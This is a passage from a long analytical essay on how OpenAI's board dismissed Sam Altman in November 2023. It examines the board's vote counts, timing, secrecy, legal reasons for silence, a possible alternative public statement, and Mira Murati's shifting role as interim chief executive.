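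Musk had also asked for an order removing Altman and Brockman from the board, ABC7 News reported. That was the closest any court came to considering whether Altman should help run OpenAI, but the judge never had to decide on the request. Any removal would have been for a breach of trust towards donors, not for a lack of candor with directors.

### Outside judgments and changes of mind

Mowshowitz has held since 2023 that Altman's conduct deserved dismissal, on simpler grounds than the directors' own. He believes that Altman misrepresented some directors' views to others to gain control of the board. Anyone who does that, he wrote in March 2024, "must be fired, full stop". If the incident happened as he believes, that standard contradicts the finding that Altman's conduct did not require removal.

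In 2024 he had little direct evidence that it did. He relied partly on a statement from the end of the review, in which Altman said that he had believed a former board member was harming OpenAI and that he should have handled the situation "with more grace and care". The statement supports the claim that Altman tried to get rid of Toner. It does not show that he misquoted McCauley, although later reporting and testimony have made that more likely.

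The advantage of a strict rule against lying to directors about one another is that a successful chief executive cannot bargain his way out of it. But the rule works only if the board is sure of the facts, and it doesn't help the board decide when or how to act. Mowshowitz considers the dismissal, as the directors carried it out, a massive error. He also wrote that Altman was "above replacement" and that he would choose Altman over the heads of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Mistral. Someone could therefore think that Altman deserved to lose his job and still worry about who would replace him.

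The New Yorker investigation of April 2026 helped the directors' case, mainly by adding incidents they had not collected. During Microsoft's first investment in 2019, Dario Amodei, who was still at OpenAI, found a provision in the deal that let Microsoft block OpenAI from mergers, which undercut the Charter's promise to assist a rival project. Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he does not remember this. In early 2024, Altman told staff that safety teams had been "looped in" on his plan for a huge chip venture. Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on the control of future AI systems, urged him not to suggest falsely that they had approved it.

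These accounts partly weaken the objection that Sutskever found a pattern because he was looking for one, since they come from other people and date from well before and after the events in his memo. But the reporters were also looking for a pattern, and Amodei runs a competitor. The 2024 incident can support the directors' judgement of Altman, but it happened too late to be one of their reasons.

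Much of the apparent change of opinion that month was older opinion becoming public. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reported that people close to Altman had privately doubted whether he could be trusted, and the memos behind the story were years old. Some people did change position. Leike had said publicly during the crisis that the board should resign, but six months later he left OpenAI, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He criticised the company's priorities but did not say the directors had been right about Altman.

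Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had taught Sutskever, praised the dismissal in October 2024, when he won a Nobel Prize. He said he was proud that one of his students had fired Altman, who he thought cared more about profit than safety. Sutskever had by then publicly regretted his part in the firing. The directors had given a different reason for it, and WilmerHale found that concerns about product safety had not led to their decision.

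Murati now agrees with the directors about much of Altman's behavior but thinks their decision to remove him nearly destroyed the company. In March 2024 she told her team that she still found the old board's actions "perplexing" and that she had given the directors only feedback Altman already knew. Her later testimony supported several of their complaints. But in June 2026 she told a Bloomberg conference that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to bring Altman back, according to iFeng's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026).

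Altman called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" at trial. He said the board had offered little justification beyond the claim that he had been less than forthcoming, Quartz (2026) reported. His defenders often cite the roughly 95 per cent of employees who signed the letter threatening to leave, because those employees, unlike the commentators, had worked with him. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher who thinks Altman too untrustworthy to lead an AGI project, replied that employees had been under strong pressure to sign and that many had a lot of money at stake. Both points are fair, but few of those employees could have known what Altman had told the board.

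## The choice of moment, the speed and the secrecy

WilmerHale found that the old board had acted on a shortened timetable and without warning, but its summary does not explain why. When the four directors signed Altman's dismissal on 16 November, Sutskever had been considering it for at least a year and the other three for only a few weeks.

Sutskever's doubts therefore go back to the autumn of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. thezvi, summarising Hagey's article, links Sutskever's wish to replace Altman to a quarrel over research. Altman had promised Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, that they could each set the direction of research, and the confusion wasted months of work. Murati wrote her list of complaints to Altman that autumn. Reuters reported that Sutskever told the jury he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time".

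He did nothing about it because he did not think he could win a vote. He testified that he was waiting for a time when "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam".

### How three departures changed the vote

OpenAI began 2023 with nine directors. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an early investor, left in March, saying he wanted to avoid conflicts with his other AI investments. Shivon Zilis also left in March, the month Musk incorporated xAI. Will Hurd left in the summer to run for president, leaving six directors. thezvi counts all three who left as allies of Altman.

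| Board in 2023 | Directors | Votes needed | Altman and his likely allies | Sutskever and the three outside directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 9 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| After Hoffman and Zilis left | 7 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| After Hurd left | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The count is least certain for Zilis. She had complained about the ChatGPT launch, but Robertson and colleagues report that when the board dismissed Altman, she sent him a sympathetic text saying she had "no idea what's going on". Hoffman is a clearer case. In messages from October 2022 that Heath quotes, Altman called him "generally a good board member" and credited him with helping to secure the first Microsoft deal. Sutskever wrote that he felt "betrayed" because Hoffman had co-founded Inflection, a competing laboratory.

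On these numbers, Sutskever and the outside directors could have outvoted Altman from March. Hurd's departure did not reduce the number of votes they needed, but it made them harder to remove. With seven directors, Altman needed to win over only one of the four to remove somebody, but with six he needed two. He proposed D'Angelo's removal in April, when he still needed only one.

Sutskever probably did not work this out so exactly, since in his deposition he could not remember who had left or why. He also had little idea how the others would vote. He testified that he had dealt with Toner and McCauley infrequently that year.

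His silence is hard to defend by the standard the board applied to Altman. A director who believes that the chief executive is lying has information his colleagues need to oversee the company, whether or not they ask for it. If he had spoken to the outside directors in the spring, they would have had half a year to check his claims. He had a reason to keep quiet, because Altman might have found out and forced him off the board, but his silence was partly why the board acted in a hurry in November.

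### From the first conversations to the vote

The deliberations began when Sutskever approached Toner that autumn. In a 2024 interview reported by Hetzner, Toner described October as the turning point. Two executives told the board what working with Altman was like and supported their accounts with screenshots. The directors then discussed what to do for several weeks.

Toner said the directors were already talking seriously about dismissing Altman by late October. That was when he tried to get her off the board and allegedly misquoted McCauley to Sutskever. The incident that most damaged the directors' trust therefore happened after these discussions had begun.

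McCauley's opinion may have mattered so much because the board was small. Altman needed four of its six votes to remove Toner. He had his own and presumably Brockman's, and Sutskever had at one point supported the idea, so McCauley's would have been the fourth. This is an inference from the numbers, but it makes an innocent misunderstanding about her position a little harder to believe.

Sutskever could not say when the outside directors asked him for screenshots, though he thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo. He had already told them what he thought of Altman, so the memos gave them evidence for a view they had heard and were inclined to accept. They do not seem to have investigated further between the memos and the vote.

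### Who knew, and how much notice they got

Sutskever sent the memos only to the outside directors. He used disappearing emails because he was worried that the memos would leak, though he called this "a generalized concern". Toner later gave the same reason as Sutskever for keeping Altman in the dark. She said that Altman would "pull out all the stops" to block the directors if he suspected they were about to act against him (The Verge, *OpenAI Helen Toner explains why Sam Altman was fired*). Apart from their lawyers, the directors told almost nobody in advance.

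Field reported that the four directors signed the document dismissing Altman on the Thursday, the day he spoke at the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco. Because they acted in writing, they did not have to give the notice that a meeting would have required.

According to a timeline Brockman published that Friday evening, Sutskever had texted Altman on Thursday night to arrange a call at noon the next day. At 12:19 on Friday, Sutskever texted Brockman, and at 12:23 he sent him a link to a call. On that call Brockman learned that he was losing his board seat but could keep his job. OpenAI published its announcement at about the same time. Murati had heard about Altman's removal the night before, and the other managers found out afterwards. *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023) reported Brockman's protest the next morning.

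Altman took the call in a Las Vegas hotel, where he was about to watch the Formula One race. Karen Hao describes the scene in her book *Empire of AI*, which the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 retells in *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026). Sutskever told him that the board had fired him and was about to announce it, and Altman asked whether he could help. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Artificial* (2024), the directors explained very little, and minutes later Altman could not get into his laptop.

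Accounts differ on how much notice Microsoft got. Axios reported that the company learned about a minute before the public, while Duhigg wrote in The New Yorker that an OpenAI executive phoned Nadella about twenty minutes before the announcement. The announcement came out at about half past three in New York, while Microsoft's shares were still trading. Companies usually hold news like this until the market closes, and the directors could have done so by waiting another half hour.

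### The case against waiting

The strongest practical reason for speed was the risk of a leak. If Altman had learned of the plan, he could have lobbied Sutskever, rallied the staff and asked investors to intervene while he was still chief executive. Toner's prediction looks sound given what Altman did over the following weekend, after the board had dismissed him. Secrecy let the board vote without his interference, but it did not prevent the decision from being reversed.

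The directors were less vulnerable to a formal counterattack than they may have felt. Altman could not remove or appoint anyone without two of their four votes. Even if he had removed Toner, the other three would have outvoted him and Brockman three to two until someone filled her seat.

Hurd's possible return was a better reason to hurry. He ended his presidential campaign on 9 October, and Toner testified that Altman expected him to come back to the board. If Hurd had returned, Altman would again have needed the vote of only one of the four to remove a director. The four could have refused to elect Hurd, but they would have had to give a reason, and Altman might well have guessed the real one.

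Sutskever changed sides after a single weekend of public pressure. Two more weeks of private doubt might have changed his mind before the dismissal. The directors would then have lost their majority, but they would also have avoided a dismissal they could not sustain with so weak a majority.

The directors had been discussing Altman for about a month without his finding out, which allows a rough estimate of the risk of a leak. At a 30 per cent chance of a leak each week, they would have had only about a one in four chance of keeping the secret that long. At 10 per cent a week, the chance is about two in three, so the lower figure is more believable. At that rate, waiting two more weeks would have carried a 19 per cent risk of a leak, and waiting four weeks 34 per cent.

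Suppose also that any leak would have ended the attempt, and that the dismissal as carried out had a 30 per cent chance of holding. Waiting two weeks would then have been worthwhile if it raised that chance to at least 37 per cent, and waiting four weeks if it raised it to at least about 46 per cent. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a short delay would have been worthwhile even if it improved the odds only a little.

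### What more time would have changed

In his deposition, Sutskever said "the process was rushed" and put this down to the board's inexperience "in board matters". He was answering OpenAI's lawyer and thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, but as a board member he was also criticising himself. The charge of inexperience applied less to D'Angelo, who ran Quora and sat on the board of Asana, a listed software company.

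It does not follow that more time would have helped with everything.

| Open point | What two weeks would have allowed | What four weeks would have added | Risk of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Altman told Sutskever about McCauley | Signed statements from both directors | Nothing | None |
| Ownership of the startup fund | A file of the company's emails and public records | Nothing | Very low |
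| The three GPT-4 features | A written record of what the safety board had approved | Perhaps interviews with its members | Low |
| The legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo | One conversation with Kwon | A written statement from him | Moderate |
| Murati's treatment and the other episodes in the memos | Interviews with one or two witnesses | Interviews with most of those named | High |
| Altman's own explanations | A hearing on the last day | The same hearing, with better questions | None, if the four had already signed |

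The directors needed little or no outside help to document the two most serious incidents, about McCauley and the GPT-4 features, and could probably have done so in a few days. They most needed to ask someone about the legal advice. McCauley confirmed in her deposition that the legal advice incident had influenced the decision, but she worded this carefully, adding that "we saw screenshots to that effect".

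Kwon's account turned out to support Murati's, so checking would have confirmed the allegation, and the directors would probably have reached the same decision. But they would have gained a witness other than Murati, whose screenshots they were reluctant to reveal. Sutskever might also have been surer of his case when the company turned against the board.

The third and fourth weeks would have gone mostly to interviews with senior staff who worked for Altman every day. These interviews were the most likely source of a leak, and they would mostly have covered his management, which mattered less to the board's case than what he had told directors. On this evidence, a delay of about two weeks was worth the risk, but four weeks probably was not. More time would also have helped the directors find allies and work out how the dismissal might affect the employee share sale, but only if they had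 used it for that.

### Secrecy from Altman and secrecy from others

Boards often dismiss chief executives without warning. In November 2022 Disney's directors replaced Bob Chapek on a Sunday evening with almost no notice, five months after extending his contract. But they had approached his predecessor, Bob Iger, two days earlier, and Iger had agreed to return before Chapek heard the news.

OpenAI's directors made little distinction between the two. The case for telling someone earlier was clearest with Murati. She had supplied most of the screenshots, and Sutskever thought she had probably seen the finished memo, so she already knew enough to ruin the plan. Yet she seems to have learned of the decision only the night before, and thezvi writes that the directors did not give her their reasons even as they asked her to take over. Keeping the decision from her did little to protect the plan,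 and it kept the directors from finding out beforehand whether she would defend it.

Kwon was harder to approach because he might have felt obliged to tell Altman, his boss, though a company's lawyer owes his duty to the company and not to its chief executive. The directors' own lawyers could have questioned him on Friday morning, shortly before the call, when a leak would have given Altman at most an hour or two of warning.

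Of those the board might have told early, Microsoft was the weakest choice, because Nadella would probably have phoned Altman immediately. But once the directors were on the call with Altman, they no longer had any reason to hide the decision from him. They could have spoken to Nadella at length that afternoon and announced the decision in the evening.

The four directors also had no need to keep Altman from answering. Delaware law lets people who act by written consent sign in advance and set a time, up to 60 days later, for the decision to take effect. The four could have signed on Thursday, put the incidents to Altman on Friday morning, and let the dismissal take effect at noon unless his answers changed their minds. Any signer could have withdrawn before noon, so Sutskever might still have wavered, but Altman would have had only a few hours to persuade him. At trial Altman said that there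 had been "misunderstandings", ABC7 News reported. He could have cleared up any misunderstandings that Friday morning, and if there were none, the directors would have had witnesses to his false answers.

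## The board's silence about its reasons

After the directors told Altman that Friday that he was fired, they no longer had a plan to hide. They still withheld nearly all of their reasons from staff and investors that weekend, and from the public for another six months.

### What the directors said, and when

OpenAI's announcement that Friday gave the reason in one sentence, saying that after "a deliberative review process" the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications" with it, which hindered its ability to carry out its responsibilities. Readers could not tell whether he had hidden serious misconduct or left out something minor. Calling the directors' private discussions a review also led people to expect findings, but nobody outside the board had seen any.

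OpenAI's directors accused Altman of something serious without saying what it was. Boards usually either avoid accusing a departing chief executive of anything or say what he did. Many say only that he is leaving to pursue other interests. When McDonald's dismissed Steve Easterbrook in November 2019, it explained in the same announcement that he had broken company policy through a consensual relationship with an employee.

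At two that afternoon, Murati and Sutskever took questions from the staff, many of them about what Altman had done. One employee asked whether they would ever find out, and Sutskever said no, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Behind the Scenes of Sam Altman’s Wild Ouster From OpenAI*. The senior executives then spent about 40 minutes on a video call pressing the other directors for examples. The directors refused, citing legal reasons, although some executives said that regulators and law enforcement were already asking them questions. At one point the executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

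On Saturday Lightcap, the chief operating officer, sent the staff his memo blaming a breakdown in communication. He wrote that the decision had nothing to do with "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices" (quoted in MacLellan, 2023, *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*). Lightcap was not a director and could only pass on what management had learned. The memo eased fears of a crime but made the dismissal look like a quarrel. It also ruled out safety practices as a reason, although the directors' complaints included what Altman had told them about safety reviews.

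In the board's next statement, on Sunday, the directors stood by their decision and wrote that Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" in dealing with them had undermined their ability to "effectively supervise the company". They now explained why candor mattered to a board, which was an improvement, but they still gave no example. Murati texted Nadella that she was "not putting [her] name on this", which Field takes to refer to the Sunday statement.

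Emmett Shear, the new interim chief executive, wrote on X on Monday that he had checked the board's reasoning before he took the job. He wrote that the directors had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety" and that their reasoning was "completely different from that", but he did not say what it was. He thought the board had handled the process and its communications very badly, and he promised to hire an independent investigator who would report within 30 days. The next day Bloomberg reported that Shear did not plan to stay unless the board documented its reasons for him.

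By then the public had heard a good deal about what had not caused the dismissal. Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking* (2023) gave the best account that week of what had, citing a person familiar with the board's thinking. This person said that no single incident had led to the dismissal, but that a majority of the directors had come to doubt that Altman was being fully candid. The account was accurate, as far as later testimony shows, but its source was anonymous and it appeared on the day Altman's return was agreed.

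In December Toner told The Wall Street Journal that the dismissal was about trust, not AI safety, but she declined to discuss specifics, Fortune reported. She first gave a fuller account on a podcast, The TED AI Show, on 28 May 2024. She accused Altman of "withholding information, misrepresenting things that were happening at the company" and sometimes lying outright (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Her examples were the ChatGPT launch, the startup fund, inaccurate information about safety processes and his attempt to push her off the board. She did not name the two executives who had come to the directors, or say which safety processes she meant.

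Toner presented the podcast as her first long interview since the inquiry into the dismissal closed, so she had probably been waiting for it to finish. That would explain why she said little between December and March. It does not explain why the directors said little about their reasons on the weekend of the dismissal, when there was no inquiry and they had the most to gain from being understood.

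### Why they said so little

On the Friday call, the directors cited legal reasons for their silence. Sutskever told the jury in 2026 that the board had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good", according to WIRED. He did not specify which advice he meant, and the advice is not public. The former directors may not be free to publish it, because the Supreme Court held in *CFTC v. Weintraub* (1985) that whoever takes control of a company also takes control of its legal privilege.

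The advice may have been legally sound. Lawyers asked how to avoid a lawsuit usually recommend saying as little as possible, and on that question they are usually right. But the directors were in far more danger from their own staff than from any court. Because clients can decline a lawyer's advice, it was the directors' job to weigh the two risks.

The lawyers' exact fear is mostly a matter of inference, but it was most likely a defamation suit. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the statement was false and that the speaker knew it was false or seriously doubted its truth. Altman would almost certainly have counted as a public figure, since he had testified to the Senate that year and toured the world meeting heads of government. The Supreme Court held in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) that failing to investigate is not enough by itself to lose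 such a case. California also lets people sued for speaking on public issues ask a court to dismiss weak suits early and make the other side pay their legal fees.

The vague wording didn't make the directors much safer from a defamation suit either. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the Supreme Court held that someone can be liable for an opinion that implies false, undisclosed facts, and "not consistently candid" implies undisclosed facts about Altman's conduct. A speaker who states true facts and then gives an opinion of them generally has better protection, because readers can judge the opinion for themselves. The remaining risk was the cost of defending a suit brought by Altman, who was rich and had even richer friends. The directors would have faced that cost even if they won.

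Employment confidentiality is another inferred reason for the silence. Californian employees have a privacy interest in their personnel files, and any reason an employer gives for a dismissal can be used against it in a lawsuit, so many companies refuse to discuss why anyone left. This was a good reason to withhold complaints that staff had made to human resources, but a weaker reason to withhold what Altman had told the board, especially once the directors had publicly accused him. The directors could also have told staff more than they told the press, because California gives extra protection to statements made without malice to people who share an interest in the subject, and courts have applied this to employers explaining a dismissal to colleagues.

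Legal privilege protects what clients and lawyers tell each other in seeking advice, but not the underlying facts. The directors could not safely have announced what their lawyers thought of Altman's conduct, because revealing some of the advice can oblige a client to reveal the rest. They could have disclosed who owned the startup fund. Privilege was a serious obstacle only in the GPT-4 Turbo incident, because that dispute was about what Kwon, the company's top lawyer, had advised.

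The best-documented reason is that the directors were protecting Murati. The blogger Manton Reece (2025) quotes a passage from Hagey's book in which they felt they could not reveal that she had given them some of their most detailed evidence. That is a decent motive, and it explains why they showed nobody the screenshots. But Hagey also reports that Murati was among the executives who gave the board 30 minutes to explain or resign, so the directors were withholding evidence from a group that included the person who had supplied it.

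As thezvi points out, protecting Murati from her colleagues does not explain why the directors kept their reasons from Murati herself. They seem to have told her by early Monday, when she texted Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons". Protecting her also cannot explain their silence about incidents she had nothing to do with, including most of what they had learned for themselves.

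Besides their legal worries, the directors had a case that was hard to summarise because it rested on a pattern rather than a single event. Unlike a forged invoice, which a board can describe in a line, each of OpenAI's incidents sounds minor alone and needs some explanation of how the board worked. The directors may also have worried that a list would look weak. That would have been a reason to improve the list before acting, which two more weeks would have allowed.

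### Other people's explanations

Nadella asked directors for specifics and could not get clear answers. On the Friday he said publicly that Microsoft remained committed to OpenAI without Altman, but by Saturday Microsoft had joined the investors pressing for his return, according to Fortune (2023). He testified in 2026 that the language about candor "just didn't sort of suffice", and that as an investor and close partner he should have heard what the incidents were, as CNBC reported in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*. Without specifics, he supposed there might have been "jealousies", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

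Nadella was defending Microsoft against Musk's claims, and it helped him to look like a baffled outsider. He also said he "never got clarity" about the lack of candor, but Toner's podcast had been available for two years by then, so he can only have meant that the directors never explained it to him. That narrower claim is believable, because the directors also refused to explain it to OpenAI's own executives on the day of the firing.

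Hoffman, who had left OpenAI's board in March and sat on Microsoft's, heard from Nadella and called around to find out whether Altman had committed some clear offence. "We were looking for embezzlement, or sexual harassment, and I just found nothing," he later said. The directors had never accused Altman of either. But companies rarely dismiss a successful chief executive overnight for anything less, so when Hoffman found no such offence, it was natural to doubt that the board had a good reason. He suggested to Nadella that the firing might be "effective-altruism craziness".

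Altman's advisers were promoting the same idea. Supporters joined him at his San Francisco house or by phone, including the investor Ron Conway, the Airbnb co-founder Brian Chesky and Chris Lehane, a crisis-communications specialist. Lehane urged him to campaign hard on social media and has insisted that rogue effective altruists organised a coup. Chesky kept in touch with the technology journalist Kara Swisher and passed on criticism of the board. Conway told The Washington Post that "a rogue board of directors" had mistreated Altman. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." Her account was secondhand, but the word "coup" did become widely used.

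The story about safety also appealed to people who sympathised with the directors, so it could spread without help from Altman's friends. In a CNN analysis that weekend, *How OpenAI so royally screwed up the Sam Altman firing*, Goldman began by writing that OpenAI's overseers feared they were building the technological equivalent of a nuclear bomb and that Altman was moving too fast. Relying on Swisher's reporting, he described the company's recent developer conference, where Altman had announced customisable versions of ChatGPT, as a step too far for the board. He thought that firing Altman might have been logical on those grounds but that the board had handled it disastrously.

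thezvi calls this narrative false and blames Altman's allies for most of it. He has written for years about the dangers of AI and dislikes seeing people who share his worries blamed for a botched dismissal, but the evidence is largely on his side. The ownership of a fund and a false report about a colleague's opinion have nothing to do with how fast anyone should build AI. Still, Altman's advisers had something to work with. Toner had ties to effective altruism, she had just published a paper that flattered Anthropic, and the directors spent part of the weekend discussing a merger with Anthropic. Without an account of the incidents, a reasonable person could look at those facts and conclude that the coup story was true.

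OpenAI's employees were in the worst position to judge. In their open letter to the board, they complained that the directors had "never provided any written evidence" despite many requests for specific facts. Most of them liked Altman and could not examine the charge against him. They could examine the board's behavior, which was the hardest part of the decision to defend. According to Field and Lopatto, Murati also said in her deposition that the board "wasn't transparent" about the firing. Directors owe their staff less disclosure than a chief executive owes his board, but people were bound to notice that the directors had dismissed Altman for withholding information and were now withholding it themselves.

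### A statement the directors could have made

The directors could have given examples without showing anyone a screenshot. Suppose they had published something like this on the Friday.

> The board has dismissed Sam Altman because it can no longer rely on what he tells it. For example, he did not tell the independent directors that he legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and they took months to establish it. We have no evidence that he profited from the fund. Last winter he told the board that the joint safety panel had approved three features of GPT-4, when it had approved only one. Last month he told one director that a second wanted a third to leave the board, which the second had not said. We do not allege theft or any other crime. An outside law firm will examine these events, Mr Altman will have the chance to answer, and we will publish the firm's findings.

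These are about 130 words. When lawyers at the Musk trial described the removal to the court, Field and Lopatto also noted the fund and the conversation about McCauley first. The three examples are tested in the table, with GPT-4 Turbo added for comparison.

| Incident | Who or what could support it | Defamation risk | Privilege | Risk of exposing a source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership of the fund | Company and public records | Very low | None | Very low, since directors found it by asking |
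| The GPT-4 features | The panel's records, and directors who heard Altman | Low | Probably none | Low |
| The conversation about McCauley | Sutskever and McCauley | Moderate, since only Sutskever heard Altman say it | None | None, since both had signed the dismissal |
| GPT-4 Turbo (left out) | Murati and Kwon | Moderate, since Sutskever knew Kwon's account only through Murati | Serious | High |

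The draft also addresses employment confidentiality, since it covers only what Altman told or failed to tell the board, not his treatment of staff. Its wording further reduces the defamation risk because the directors describe what Altman said and what was true without calling him a liar, which would require knowing his intent. A cautious lawyer would still have objected, and might have cut the third example. The other two would still have answered Nadella's question and shown Hoffman that he didn't need to look for embezzlement.

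The ChatGPT launch is the obvious omission from the board's explanation. Anyone could have checked it, and mentioning it would have exposed nobody. It was the headline of Daily Journal's report on Toner's testimony, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). But it would have been odd for Sutskever to sign a statement citing the launch, since he had not told the other directors about it either.

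A statement like this would have caused problems. Because Microsoft shared the safety panel, the directors would have had to warn Nadella before describing its decisions, and perhaps ask for his consent. Regulators would have asked for the documents. Altman's side would have replied that the fund was a temporary convenience, the features an honest mistake and McCauley's supposed opinion a misunderstanding, and some readers would have found all three replies persuasive. But the directors had witnesses and records to use in a dispute about what Altman did, and almost nothing to offer in the one they actually had, about whether they were zealots.

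### Whether any explanation would have been enough

A sceptic can answer that the staff and investors had too much at stake for three examples to change their minds, and there is good evidence for this. Sutskever and Murati knew more of the case against Altman than any other employees, and both signed the letter demanding that the board resign. Murati signed it first, within hours of hearing the reasons from the directors. Thrive put its investment on hold within hours of the dismissal and suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman came back. Its founder, Josh Kushner, has said that after hearing from Altman "we just immediately went to war". An example about a safety panel probably would not have changed his mind.

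The case for an explanation is stronger with the staff, because their threat to leave could have emptied the company. The executives began on Friday by asking for reasons and only later demanded that the directors resign. Some employees hesitated to sign the letter, and colleagues called and messaged to beg them to sign. If the board had given them three specific examples, they would at least have had something to say in reply. Almost everyone signed, which mattered because a company can survive losing a third of its staff much more easily than losing nearly all of them.

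Sutskever and Murati are also imperfect evidence of how others would have reacted to the board's reasons. They signed the employee letter on Monday, when the choice seemed to be between Altman and no company, and Sutskever never withdrew his complaints about Altman. A statement on Friday would have reached people before that seemed to be the choice, and before Altman's advisers had given newspapers their own account. By Sunday night, when the board finally wrote about its ability to supervise the company, even a full list of incidents would probably have sounded like an excuse.

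A proper statement of the board's reasons would most likely have improved the directors' chances without making success probable. Unlike another two weeks of preparation, it carried no risk of a leak, so even a small improvement would have justified it unless the legal danger was much greater than it appears.

Giving reasons would also have helped the directors after they lost. WilmerHale investigated the old board's complaints, but the public did not know what those were, so OpenAI could publish a summary that left out the main incidents. If the directors had named three of them on 17 November, readers would have expected the new board to report what its lawyers had found on each.

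## Preparation for the reaction of staff, executives and partners

Even a good statement of reasons would have needed someone to defend it inside the company. Of the four directors, only Sutskever worked with the staff every day. He recalled that Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time and that he saw McCauley at the office about as often as the board met. When employees gathered that Friday afternoon, they put their questions to Sutskever and to Murati, who had been interim chief executive for less than two hours.

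That Monday, MacLellan asked specialists in corporate governance what had gone wrong. She wrote that any board replacing a chief executive aims for an orderly transition. Laurie Yoler, an investor who has sat on more than 25 Silicon Valley boards, said that directors in any industry need to know how to deal with big partners and employees. Jo-Ellen Pozner, who teaches management at Santa Clara University, thought the Friday announcement had deprived staff of conversations that might have reassured them. Evan Epstein, a law professor, found it hard to believe that the chairman had not known about the decision beforehand. Sutskever had written a memo about the chairman as well as one about Altman, which might explain why the chairman was not told.

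A board that is about to remove a powerful chief executive needs roughly the following.

| What the board needs | What it should provide | OpenAI's board on 17 November |
|---|---|---|
| A committed successor | Someone who has accepted the job and will defend the decision | Murati had accepted, but had known of the decision for one night |
| Support from key executives | Enough senior people who will stay and say so | None secured. The board expected Brockman to remain as president, and he resigned that day |
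| A plan for the largest partner | A director who makes the call, and something the partner can tell its customers | Minutes of notice to Microsoft, and no examples |
| A briefing for staff | Reasons, and answers to the obvious questions | A meeting within two hours, without examples |
| Advisers for the board | Help with law, staff, partners and the press | Lawyers, whose advice Sutskever later called poor |
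| A fallback | An agreed response if staff or investors revolt | None that any director has described |

The directors were better prepared than their critics usually acknowledge. They had lawyers and a willing interim chief executive, but they had never asked her whether she would defend Altman's removal.

### Murati as interim chief executive

Murati seemed a sensible choice for interim CEO. She ran the teams that built ChatGPT, the staff knew her, and she had told the directors herself what was wrong with Altman's management. They appear to have assumed that, having given them so much evidence, she would support his removal.

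According to Toner's testimony, quoted by Field, Murati told the board that she did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless it could "legitimize" the decision. Toner thought only Murati could do that. She said that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". She added that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her own conversations with the directors had contributed to the decision.

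Murati describes her part differently. "The board sought feedback, and I shared what I was seeing," she told The New Yorker, adding that she stood behind all of it. iFeng reported that at the Bloomberg conference in June 2026 she said that, however messy it looked from outside, she had known at every point what she had to do, which was to provide continuity, restore order and get the team working again.

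Mira Murati's position is coherent, because an executive who answers the board's questions about her boss has not promised to defend whatever the board does next. But she then accepted Altman's job as interim CEO, which gave everyone at OpenAI reason to think she was at least willing to go along with his removal. If she was not, she should have refused the job on Thursday night.

By the end of the weekend Murati was working against the board's decision. She and Altman exchanged 78 text messages in 14 hours between Sunday evening and Monday morning. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to a "configuration", that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it would not work, and that they needed to prepare for "plan b". Later he asked whether things were going well or badly, and Murati answered, "Directionally very bad."

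Fortune noted that the exchange inspired many jokes during the Musk trial, but it was serious for the directors because their own interim chief executive was reporting on their deliberations to the man they had dismissed. She told him that they did not want him in their meeting and meant to have a new chief executive, not her, in place that night. When he asked whether it was time to send the staff's letter, she said it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just did not want his "hand on agi".

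She also told Altman she was "hoping Satya can help undo this", and she asked Microsoft's Satya Nadella for a public statement of support so that OpenAI would not lose researchers to "Demis or Elon" (Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk). On Monday morning she told Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign". When he asked whether it was for real this time, she replied, "It seems so," and added, "Ilya signed our petition."

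Toner's remark about the wind therefore fits Friday better than Sunday, because by Sunday Murati had stopped waiting. Field reports from the texts that she had by then rehired Altman in some capacity, and that D'Angelo knew. In their letter, which Murati signed first, the staff complained that the directors had replaced her "against the best interests of the company". This is the letter's weakest complaint, because no board can keep an interim chief executive who is using the post to reverse the decision that put her in it.

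She has said she changed sides because she saw the company collapsing. The New Yorker investigation suggests another reason. A person with knowledge of the conversation said Altman had conveyed to her that his allies were "going all out" and "finding bad things" to damage her reputation. Altman does not recall this. Both may have played a part, but fear of the company's collapse is enough to explain what she did, even if she had not changed her mind about Altman.

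The directors had some warning that Mira Murati might give in to pressure. By Hagey's account, she had once promised Altman not to share her feedback with the board, and later shared much of it in private. The directors could reasonably conclude that she would tell them the truth, but they had no reason to think she would repeat it in front of 700 colleagues who wanted Altman back.

### What Sutskever expected of the staff

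Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly about Altman's removal either way. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why, he answered, "That's what I thought."

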